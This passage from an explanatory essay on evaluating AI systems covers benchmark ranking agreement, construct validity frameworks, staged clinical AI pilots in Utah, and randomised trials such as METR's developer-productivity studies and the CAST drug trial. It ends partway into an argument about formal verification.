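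One cause is unequal preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that comparisons are distorted when developers use knowledge of a test's format and subject in training, even if no test question leaks. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. The average τ rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on two mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs no separate training examples.

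This helps companies that plan to adapt a model to their own task, but anyone who uses a model as released still faces the original disagreement. The largest model in Zhang and colleagues' study also had only 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest systems.

Rankings can also agree because the tests reflect a model's general strength rather than the specific ability each is meant to measure. After the equal training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across models. Kearns finds that model size predicts benchmark results so strongly that estimates of separate abilities tend to become estimates of size. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) ran 29 models on school-style tests written in several languages and on translations of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in English. On three of the native tests, τ with the translated version was between 0.87 and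 0.89, and the top five models were identical. But the paper warns that strong models do well on almost everything, so the match does not prove that a translated test measures the same knowledge as a native one.

When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Hardt notes that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order at the top. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on the third. If the benchmark adds up each model's ranks, A leads with 4 to B's 5 (lower is better). Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. With A's and B's answers unchanged, A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead.

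Large differences between models tend to persist when the test changes, but small ones often do not. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in six benchmarks and found that most models scored lower but largely kept their order. *Position* (2025) tested seven small models and found that natural rewordings could shift accuracy by 10 to 50 points, enough to reorder some of them. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one model in the middle, adapted for finance, moved across nine positions depending on the benchmark and scoring method.

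## The case for validating the measure itself

Held-out tests and stable rankings show which system does better on a set of questions, but not what the questions measure. Psychologists have long faced this problem, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly to check a test against it. Many of them hold that a score is only a count of right answers until someone has argued for its link to a concept and tested that link.

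How much evidence is needed to link a score to a claim depends on the claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its score is fairly good evidence that it can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, because the skills overlap. The score is much weaker evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, since human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which the contest hardly tests.

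### From a word to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level scheme from political science. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, with a list of observable signs to count and a rule for combining them. The *instrument* is whatever produces the numbers, including the questions, any instructions to human markers and the scoring code. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

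Suppose a company wants to measure "reasoning" in language models. People use the word for proving theorems, weighing evidence in court, planning a journey and noticing that an argument is bad. The company might narrow it to drawing correct conclusions from information in the question, and choose correct answers to logic puzzles, number sequences and planning problems as signs of it. It might combine the three scores by taking a plain average. The company then writes 100 questions of each kind, with an answer key and a program that accepts only exact matches, and tests two models. Model A gets 90% of the logic puzzles, 90% of the sequences and 30% of the planning problems right. Model B gets 70% of each right.

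Both models score 70%. If the company had defined reasoning by the weakest of the three skills, because real problems often need all three, B would have scored 70% and the other model 30%. Checking the code cannot show which rule is right, because that depends on what the company means by reasoning. But if the program rejected "21." because the answer key has "21", a programmer could fix that without deciding what reasoning means.

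Wallach and colleagues want developers to separate these two kinds of dispute, partly so that people who cannot read scoring code can still contest a definition. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only in broad terms. Both relied on online workers, who had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

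### Four kinds of evidence

*Content* evidence, which comes largely from expert judgement, concerns whether the questions cover the concept and leave out what doesn't belong to it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a high score is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers.

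*Criterion* evidence comes from comparing the score with an outcome people care about or a measure they already trust. For an essay grader, the criterion could be the judgement of experienced examiners who have not seen its marks. Field trial results can also serve as a criterion.

*Convergent* evidence shows that the score agrees with other measures of the same concept, and *discriminant* evidence shows that it agrees less with measures of different concepts. Researchers look for both in a table of correlations. Suppose a developer has a new reasoning test and runs five models on it, on an older reasoning test and on a history quiz. From best to worst, the new test ranks them A, B, C, D, E. The older test ranks them B, A, D, C, E, and the quiz ranks them A, B, C, E, D. Spearman's correlation between two rankings of n models is

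ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the two reasoning tests, four models differ by one place each, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The other pairs work the same way.

| | New reasoning test | Older reasoning test | History quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reasoning test | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Older reasoning test | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| History quiz | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |

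The new test passes the convergent check, because 0.8 is a strong agreement with the older reasoning test. It fails the discriminant check, because it agrees even more closely with the history quiz. Perhaps its puzzles are full of historical references and reward models that know the facts. A developer who had looked only at the 0.8 would have missed this. (Five models are far too few for a real analysis, since one swapped pair moves the correlation by 0.1.)

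In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. They grouped benchmarks meant to measure similar things, ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the average correlation within groups with that between groups. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly, which is a convergent failure. Benchmarks for abilities such as knowledge and reasoning often correlated as strongly across groups as within them, which is a discriminant failure. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, correlated more strongly than benchmarks that shared a concept.

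Desai and colleagues' most worrying case is BBQ, a set of questions developers use to measure bias about people from different social groups. Their ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembled the rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so a company could improve its reported bias score by making its model better at reasoning.

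The general overlap between abilities is harder to interpret. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones at most things, so even good tests of separate abilities would have correlated. Comparing models of similar size would be a fairer test. Weak agreement among safety benchmarks is also ambiguous, because two benchmarks may measure different but equally reasonable ideas of safety. Desai and colleagues had no validated benchmark to use as a standard, so they compared each benchmark with a group of benchmarks that could itself be flawed. They treat a failed check as a reason to look more closely at a benchmark, which seems right.

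A bad measure can also correlate well with what it is meant to measure. Medical spending would probably pass a convergent check against illness across all patients, even though it understated the needs of Black patients.

### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what makes a measure valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts.

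Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of law-like relations to other concepts and to observable things. A measure is valid to the extent that its scores follow those relations. For example, if the theory holds that reasoning is related to working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) but not to emotional intelligence, scores on a reasoning test should correlate only with the former.

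Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane held that validity belongs to what people conclude from a score and do with it. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this account as

M ∧ A → I

where M is the measured performance, A the assumptions and I the conclusion. Whoever uses the score must state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives and every model did badly. Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are simply unpredictable. That conclusion assumes that the sample was large enough and that the data included the factors that matter. Without evidence for both assumptions, the low scores show only that these models failed on these data.

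Denny Borsboom and two co-authors gave a simpler and stricter definition of validity in 2004. A test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature is real and makes the mercury expand. By this definition, "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size."

The accounts differ in how they would assess the patient score. Cronbach and Meehl would compare it with other measures and find that patients with equal scores were not equally ill. Messick and Kane would ask how the hospital meant to use it, since the same score could be valid for planning next year's budget but invalid for assigning nurses. Borsboom would object to how the score is produced, because spending depends on more than illness, so patients' scores can differ for reasons other than need.

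### Freiesleben's case for the network

For language models, Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account. Borsboom's account would require researchers to show that a model has reasoning as an internal attribute, and doesn't just behave as if it did. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

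A follower of Borsboom could accept this and conclude that nobody should claim to measure reasoning in language models. Freiesleben thinks that would give up too much, because terms like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. The follower could instead say that the ability is the behaviour itself. But a model's behaviour on one set of tasks does not cause its behaviour on another, so the two can only be correlated, and the network account already uses such correlations.

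Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion but offer little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical concepts usually need a network to support them. Freiesleben's account therefore combines easily with Messick and Kane's, and Freiesleben expects to need theirs more once people start arguing about the legal and ethical uses of scores.

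Borsboom objected that researchers can unambiguously identify few, if any, theoretical terms in psychology by their relations to other terms. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks of relations are sparse because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas researchers can give a language model as many as they like. This answers the complaint about sparse data but doesn't fully answer Borsboom, since two different concepts could still have very similar relations to everything else.

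To build the network, Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities such as reasoning, and groups those abilities under one general factor. The developer would build a benchmark for each reasoning task, combine the results into a reasoning score and check whether it relates to other abilities as the theory predicts. Some studies report models with excellent reasoning but poor working memory, which would be unexpected under the theory. Either the benchmarks are faulty or the theory does not fit language models, and the developer cannot tell which from the correlations alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because careful validation is still new in machine learning.

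There is also evidence against the theory. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmark results of 591 language models into abilities taken from the theory. They got an acceptable fit only with a general factor that affected every benchmark and a second, mixed factor. Kearns concludes that researchers should work upwards from data on models rather than import a whole theory of human abilities. Freiesleben accepts that the network may need revision, but wants to begin with the human theory because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense.

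### Estimating abilities from a leaderboard

Kearns tried the upward route with public results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that were difficult for earlier language models. The method builds on the standard factor model

x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of scores, f its underlying abilities, L the strength with which each ability affects each score, and e the error peculiar to each test. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability have large entries in the same column of L. Discriminant validity means that tests of other abilities have smaller entries there.

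The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Correlations reached 0.93 for two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list, and fell to 0.11 for a sports task and a puzzle about liars. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts, the average was still 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

In the standard model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns then let size influence the abilities and replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. The three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns argues that the dominant factor had been a stand-in for size. But a version with the curve and no information about size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant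 factor, so the evidence that this factor stood in for size is weaker than Kearns suggests.

Kearns also hid each task in turn and used the estimated abilities to predict the best models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The tasks were all multiple-choice and fairly artificial. No theory had predicted how they would group together, and Kearns interpreted the groups only after seeing them. The method is useful for looking for separate abilities, but it doesn't yet show that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after.

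### What 445 benchmarks reported

Most benchmark designers do far less than this. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 for benchmarks of language models. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model then screened out the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept 445 of these. One reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper's concept, tasks, scoring and claims, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories.

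- Of the 445 papers, 21.8% gave no definition of what they measured. Among those that did, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so about 59% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition or none.
- Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from whatever data was easiest to get.
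- Just over half, 53.4%, offered some evidence of construct validity. The reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the design captured what users want.

These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search also missed benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

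Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the concept and its parts, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, and choose representative questions. If they reuse data, they should explain its limits. They should also check whether the questions appeared in models' training data, report statistical uncertainty, study models' errors, and justify the link between the tasks and the concept.

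Bean and colleagues try these out on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its designers wrote new questions, said that the difficulty came from both reading and logic, and gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not count against its reasoning. However, they did not analyse errors. Models also later did noticeably worse on similar new problems, which suggests that some models had seen the originals in training. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but want more argument before anyone treats its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning".

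The review shows that readers often have no way to tell good benchmarks from bad ones. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, go too far in concluding from it that missing validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A designer who published no evidence may still have built a good test, and GSM8K shows that a flawed benchmark can support a narrow claim.

### Defining the concept as whatever the test measures

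*Operationalism* is the view that a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. On this view, "reasoning" means whatever the reasoning test measures, so there is no gap between the concept and the measure. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued for a view of this kind in the 1920s, and many machine learning researchers follow it in their papers without saying so.

In *AI Operationalism*, Mussgnug examines research that estimates poverty from phone records and satellite images. In 2015, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues trained a system on the phone records of people in Rwanda. Their label came from a phone survey in which about 900 subscribers answered questions about household possessions. When they averaged the predictions by district, the results correlated at 0.916 with a wealth index from a national household survey. They described this as predicting poverty, though they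 had predicted one index of possessions.

Critics usually attribute such wording to carelessness. Mussgnug argues that it can also serve a purpose, because the word "poverty" makes the result look relevant to policy before anyone has shown that the index suits the policy. Mussgnug sees some value in limited and responsible operationalism. One team stated that "poverty" in their paper meant a particular international index, so readers could see exactly what the system predicted and judge whether it was what they needed.

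A definition of this kind makes clear what the researchers mean, but people still have to decide what to do with the result. Being poor in Berlin differs from being poor in rural Africa, and an emergency payment may call for a different measure from a ten-year plan. An insurer could likewise define "need" as cost, and the patient score would then measure need well. But whether the hospital should assign its nurses to the patients with the highest bills would still depend on need in the ordinary sense.

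### When prediction is enough

Others argue that a system that predicts well needs no theory of what it measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree if the only question is how often the system will match the label on new cases from the same source. A shop that forecasts next week's orders is in this position, because it wants to know the number of orders itself rather than some hidden concept behind it.

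The cost predictor also forecast its label well, but problems arose when hospitals treated its forecasts as a measure of need. Freiesleben and Zezulka use WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark, as a milder example. Its scores can show which method forecasts better on average. A government choosing a forecasting system also needs to know whether the scores reflect the consequences of its decisions, because a missed flood may do far more harm than many small temperature errors.

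One way to validate benchmark scores is to show that they reliably predict success in real use, which is called criterion evidence. A tougher version of the argument against validation is that nobody needs to know what the scores measure if they predict this success, but that still relies on criterion evidence. Such evidence is available only where somebody has recorded the real outcome, and people often disagree about what that outcome is for abstract goals such as fairness or good reasoning.

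### The cost of validation

Validation takes work that a simple leaderboard doesn't require. Desai and colleagues needed 53 × 56 = 2,968 model-benchmark pairings for their correlation table, each with up to 1,000 questions. Freiesleben's approach would require a benchmark for every task that falls under reasoning, and more for the neighbouring abilities. Wallach and colleagues also want researchers to check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new setting, so the work has to be repeated.

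Sharing data can reduce some of this cost. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Researchers can search the individual answers for signs of faulty or leaked questions, which don't show up in a total score, without paying to run the models again. The cost of deciding what a concept should include is harder to reduce, because that work requires people who understand the subject and often people whom the score will affect.

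Some developers told Wallach and colleagues that existing tests more or less work and that they had no time or money to consult social scientists. Wallach and colleagues reply that developers can use the four levels without consulting anyone, but that outside advice is wise when a score will inform important decisions. They concede that no fixed point marks when a measure is valid enough. A developer choosing between two early prototypes can accept a rough benchmark, but a hospital deciding who gets a nurse should ask for much stronger evidence that its measure is valid.

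## The case for trials in real use

Even when a measure of need is valid, acting on it may not help patients, as the Camden trial of nurse visits illustrated. Many doctors and programme evaluators conclude from results like this that only outcomes in real use can show whether a system does what its makers hoped.

A system's effect also depends on the people who use it. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, give the example of a rail operator that wants AI software to rank job applicants. Recruiters who are short of time may interview whoever ranks first, so that the ranking in effect makes the decision. Testing the software's accuracy on old applications would not reveal this. Holmes and colleagues want the operator to choose metrics only after asking the people involved what they need to know. Staff might want to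 know, for instance, whether the tool saves time or creates more work.

*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should regard a medical AI system as a kind of treatment and judge it by what happens to patients, so that accuracy matters only as a means to better health.

### The ladder of trials

A full trial is expensive, and an untested system could hurt people, so developers usually start with cheaper and safer checks. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart drugs, sets out six stages. The first uses past records from the developers' own source, and the second uses past records from other places and later years. The remaining four are silent running, a small study of how clinicians use the system, a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing, and monitoring after release.

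Testing a system on past records is simple when it only predicts something. It is harder when the system recommends an action, because the records contain only the results of what doctors did. Suppose a system would give drug A to all of 100 similar patients. Doctors gave A to 20 of them, and 15 recovered. Applying that recovery rate to all 100 gives an estimate of 75 recoveries, which is right only if the 20 were like the other 80. If doctors saved A for patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded this, the estimate is too high. *AI as an intervention* recommends a more careful version of this calculation, called off-policy evaluation, for choosing among models before a costly trial.

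In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system receives live cases but the staff don't see its answers. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a hospital organisation in Britain's National Health Service did this with software that reads chest X-rays. Researchers reviewed the outputs afterwards, but no radiologist saw them at the time, so the software could not delay anyone's care or lead a radiologist to defer to it. Silent running can also expose practical faults that tests on old records miss, such as missing data or answers that arrive too late to use.

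However, *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running can't directly establish whether a system reduces pathologists' workload, because staff don't act on its outputs. To find out, a hospital has to let staff act on the outputs, and it can limit the risk by having doctors check them closely at first.

Monitoring continues after release because patients and medical practice change, but it is the least developed stage of evaluation. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that existing frameworks do not specify when a warning sign should lead to a new formal evaluation. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on systems after release, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire their models.

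### Staged review in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system can write a patient's first prescription for acne treatment. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and that the company will refer severe cases to a doctor. The company's plan has three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

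| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | None given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

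The company can move up a stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the system's outputs.

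This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it involves too few patients to rule out rare harms. By the same calculation as for self-driving cars, if none of 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A first stage with no serious adverse events would show even less about the system alone, because two physicians will have stopped any bad prescriptions they noticed. Neither target measures whether patients' skin improves. Testing whether the app improves it would require a comparison group, since acne can clear up without treatment, but every patient in the announced plan uses the app.

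An earlier Utah pilot shows that whether a system meets its target can depend on how "agreement" is defined. A system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician had doubts, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. The system would therefore meet a 95% target like Nolla's only if approval by either physician counted as agreement.

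The sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company, though the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. The state's medical licensing board was unhappy that it learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April it called for an immediate suspension.

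### How a randomised trial works

Suppose a clinic offers an acne app to anyone who wants it and finds that users' skin improves more than other patients'. The users may be younger, have milder acne, or take better care of their skin. The clinic could adjust for age and severity, but not for things it never recorded.

*Randomisation* deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the system. The two groups then differ only by luck at the start, even in ways that nobody measured, and the size of that luck is something statisticians can calculate. The estimated effect is

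average outcome of everyone assigned to the system − average outcome of everyone assigned to the control group

Some people who are offered the system will ignore it, and some in the other group will find a way to use it. If the researchers switched these people between groups or dropped them, the groups would no longer differ only by chance. Counting everyone in the group they were assigned to avoids this, but it measures the effect of offering the system, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

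Researchers must also choose what to randomise. A doctor who sees the system's advice for half of their patients may learn from it and change how they treat the other half. Randomising whole clinics avoids this, but usually requires more patients.

*Blinding* means hiding who is in which group. In a drug trial, patients and doctors often can't tell the drug from a placebo. Blinding participants rarely works in AI trials, because people know whether they are using AI. But researchers can still blind the people grading the results, for example by shuffling essays written with and without AI and removing anything that identifies the group.

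Researchers should choose one main outcome before they start a trial. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, and the system affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like an effect. *Pre-registration* means publishing the main outcome and the planned analysis in a dated registry before collecting data. Readers can then check whether the researchers changed either one after seeing the results, such as by switching from a measure that gave 91% agreement to one that gave 97%.

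### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of smokers who get the usual advice quit, and a company hopes that its chatbot will raise this to 20%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the power). For success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

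people. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For the chatbot,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.0225 ≈ 73

If the chatbot raises the rate to only 10%, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 5. The denominator is then nine times smaller, and each group needs about 430 people.

A 5% threshold for statistical significance may be too lenient for a new field in which researchers have many ways to analyse their data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and increases the sample size each trial needs by about 70%.

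| Quit rate with usual advice | Quit rate with chatbot | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 73 | 123 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 733 |
| 5% | 6% | about 8,150 | about 13,800 |

A one-point gain could matter a great deal across a whole country, but a single clinic has no hope of detecting it.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, ran one of the best-known randomised trials of AI in ordinary work. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly every task the researchers chose at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI. When AI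 was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their time by 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%, so a survey of developers or experts would have wrongly suggested that AI saved time.

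The choice of outcome mattered too. Earlier trials had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, and both can rise without anyone getting more done. In METR's trial, Becker and colleagues found that developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain. The researchers instead defined the tasks first and then measured how long each one took.

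The setting mattered as well. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same set task and found that those with AI were about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. METR's developers, who were slower with AI, were working on large projects they already knew well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for other projects or later models. It was also statistically fairly weak, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer and a p-value of about 0.03, well above the 0.005 threshold.

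METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) published these estimates alongside the original one:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
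| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The new estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

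A trial could miss a large effect if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer submits only tasks on which AI makes no difference, even a perfectly randomised trial will measure no saving. Randomisation makes the comparison fair among the tasks in the trial, but it provides no information about the tasks left out.

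METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the estimates are likely too low. But it calls the data only very weak evidence of how large the increase was. Timing tasks had also become harder, because some developers did other work while an AI agent was running.

METR is considering several new designs. It could run shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, or go back to giving everyone the same tasks, which would prevent developers from withholding tasks but would be less like real work. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from choosing tasks based on how much they expect AI to help, but METR expects even more of them to refuse to take part. None of these designs fully solves the problem, since people who rely on a tool have good reason not to give it up for a trial.

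### Trials and the pace of new models

By the time METR published its slowdown result in July 2025, developers were already moving to more capable tools. The Utah acne pilot must spend at least 12 weeks in its first two stages, and its developer may well want to update the system in that time. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that AI systems change faster than conventional trials can follow.

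The delay varies a lot because a trial's length depends partly on how soon the outcome appears. METR's tasks took about two hours on average, so researchers can measure a new tool's effect on them fairly quickly. Effects on patients' survival or pupils' education can take years to appear, and more computing power won't make them appear sooner.

A trial of an old version can still be useful. If nurse visits failed to keep patients out of hospital, a better ranking of the same patients would probably not make the programme work. According to the guidelines, researchers whose results depend on the model should fix its version for the length of the trial and report exactly which one they used. The review of AI for heart drugs similarly recommends that developers lock the model before silent running begins. But an organisation that updates its system afterwards has to decide whether the change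 is large enough to need a new trial, and there are no settled rules for that.

### When the outcome is itself a proxy

A trial can also measure the wrong thing. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect these drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

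CAST's researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients to see whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats. They did in 75% of patients, and only these patients entered the randomised part of the trial, so the treatment had already succeeded by the proxy in everyone who took part. The researchers then randomly assigned patients to continue on a drug or receive a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991). *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the follow-up trial of the third drug, moricizine, which the researchers also stopped early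 because of excess deaths.

If CAST had used extra heartbeats as its main outcome, a large, randomised and blinded trial would have supported using drugs that more than doubled the death rate. Randomisation cannot prevent this, because it makes a comparison fair whether or not the outcome is worth comparing. *Principles and Guidelines* calls a well-measured effect on a poorly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question".

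Yet CAST is also one of the best arguments for trials. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the danger had not shown up in earlier records of more than 3,000 patients on encainide and flecainide. When a heart patient dies of an irregular heartbeat, the disease seems to be the cause, and it is hard to tell that a drug was responsible without a comparison group. CAST exposed the harm with about a quarter as many patients on the drugs because it had a control group and counted deaths.

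Few AI systems can be judged by an outcome as clear as death. A school that adopts an essay grader wants pupils to write better, and would need a measure of writing to find out whether they do. A trial of the grader would therefore need the same kind of validation as a benchmark, which is why *Principles and Guidelines* includes construct validity among its five principles. The other four concern whether the system caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, whether the statistics support it, and whether outsiders can check the work. Its 33 guidelines include tracking who actually used AI and recording harms such as the loss of skills.

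Under the guidelines, researchers should also state exactly whom and what a result covers. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended CAST's result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not enrolled. A suitably narrow claim from METR's first trial would be that allowing experienced developers to use early-2025 AI tools on large projects they knew well increased their time per task by an estimated 19%. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the guidelines are more reliable.

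## Can a proof show that a specification matches what was meant?

If a hospital could prove that its system does what its doctors want, it would have much less need for trials. The proof would have to show that the program never breaks its specification, which programmers can already do, and that the specification says what the doctors want. Critics of verification have argued since the 1970s that no proof can show the second.

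### The argument step by step

Let P be everything a program does, as a set of pairs that each join an input to the program's output. Let F be the set of pairs that the formal specification accepts, and M the set that its authors meant to accept. Verification shows that

P ⊆ F

which means that the specification accepts everything the program does. The authors want to know that

P ⊆ M

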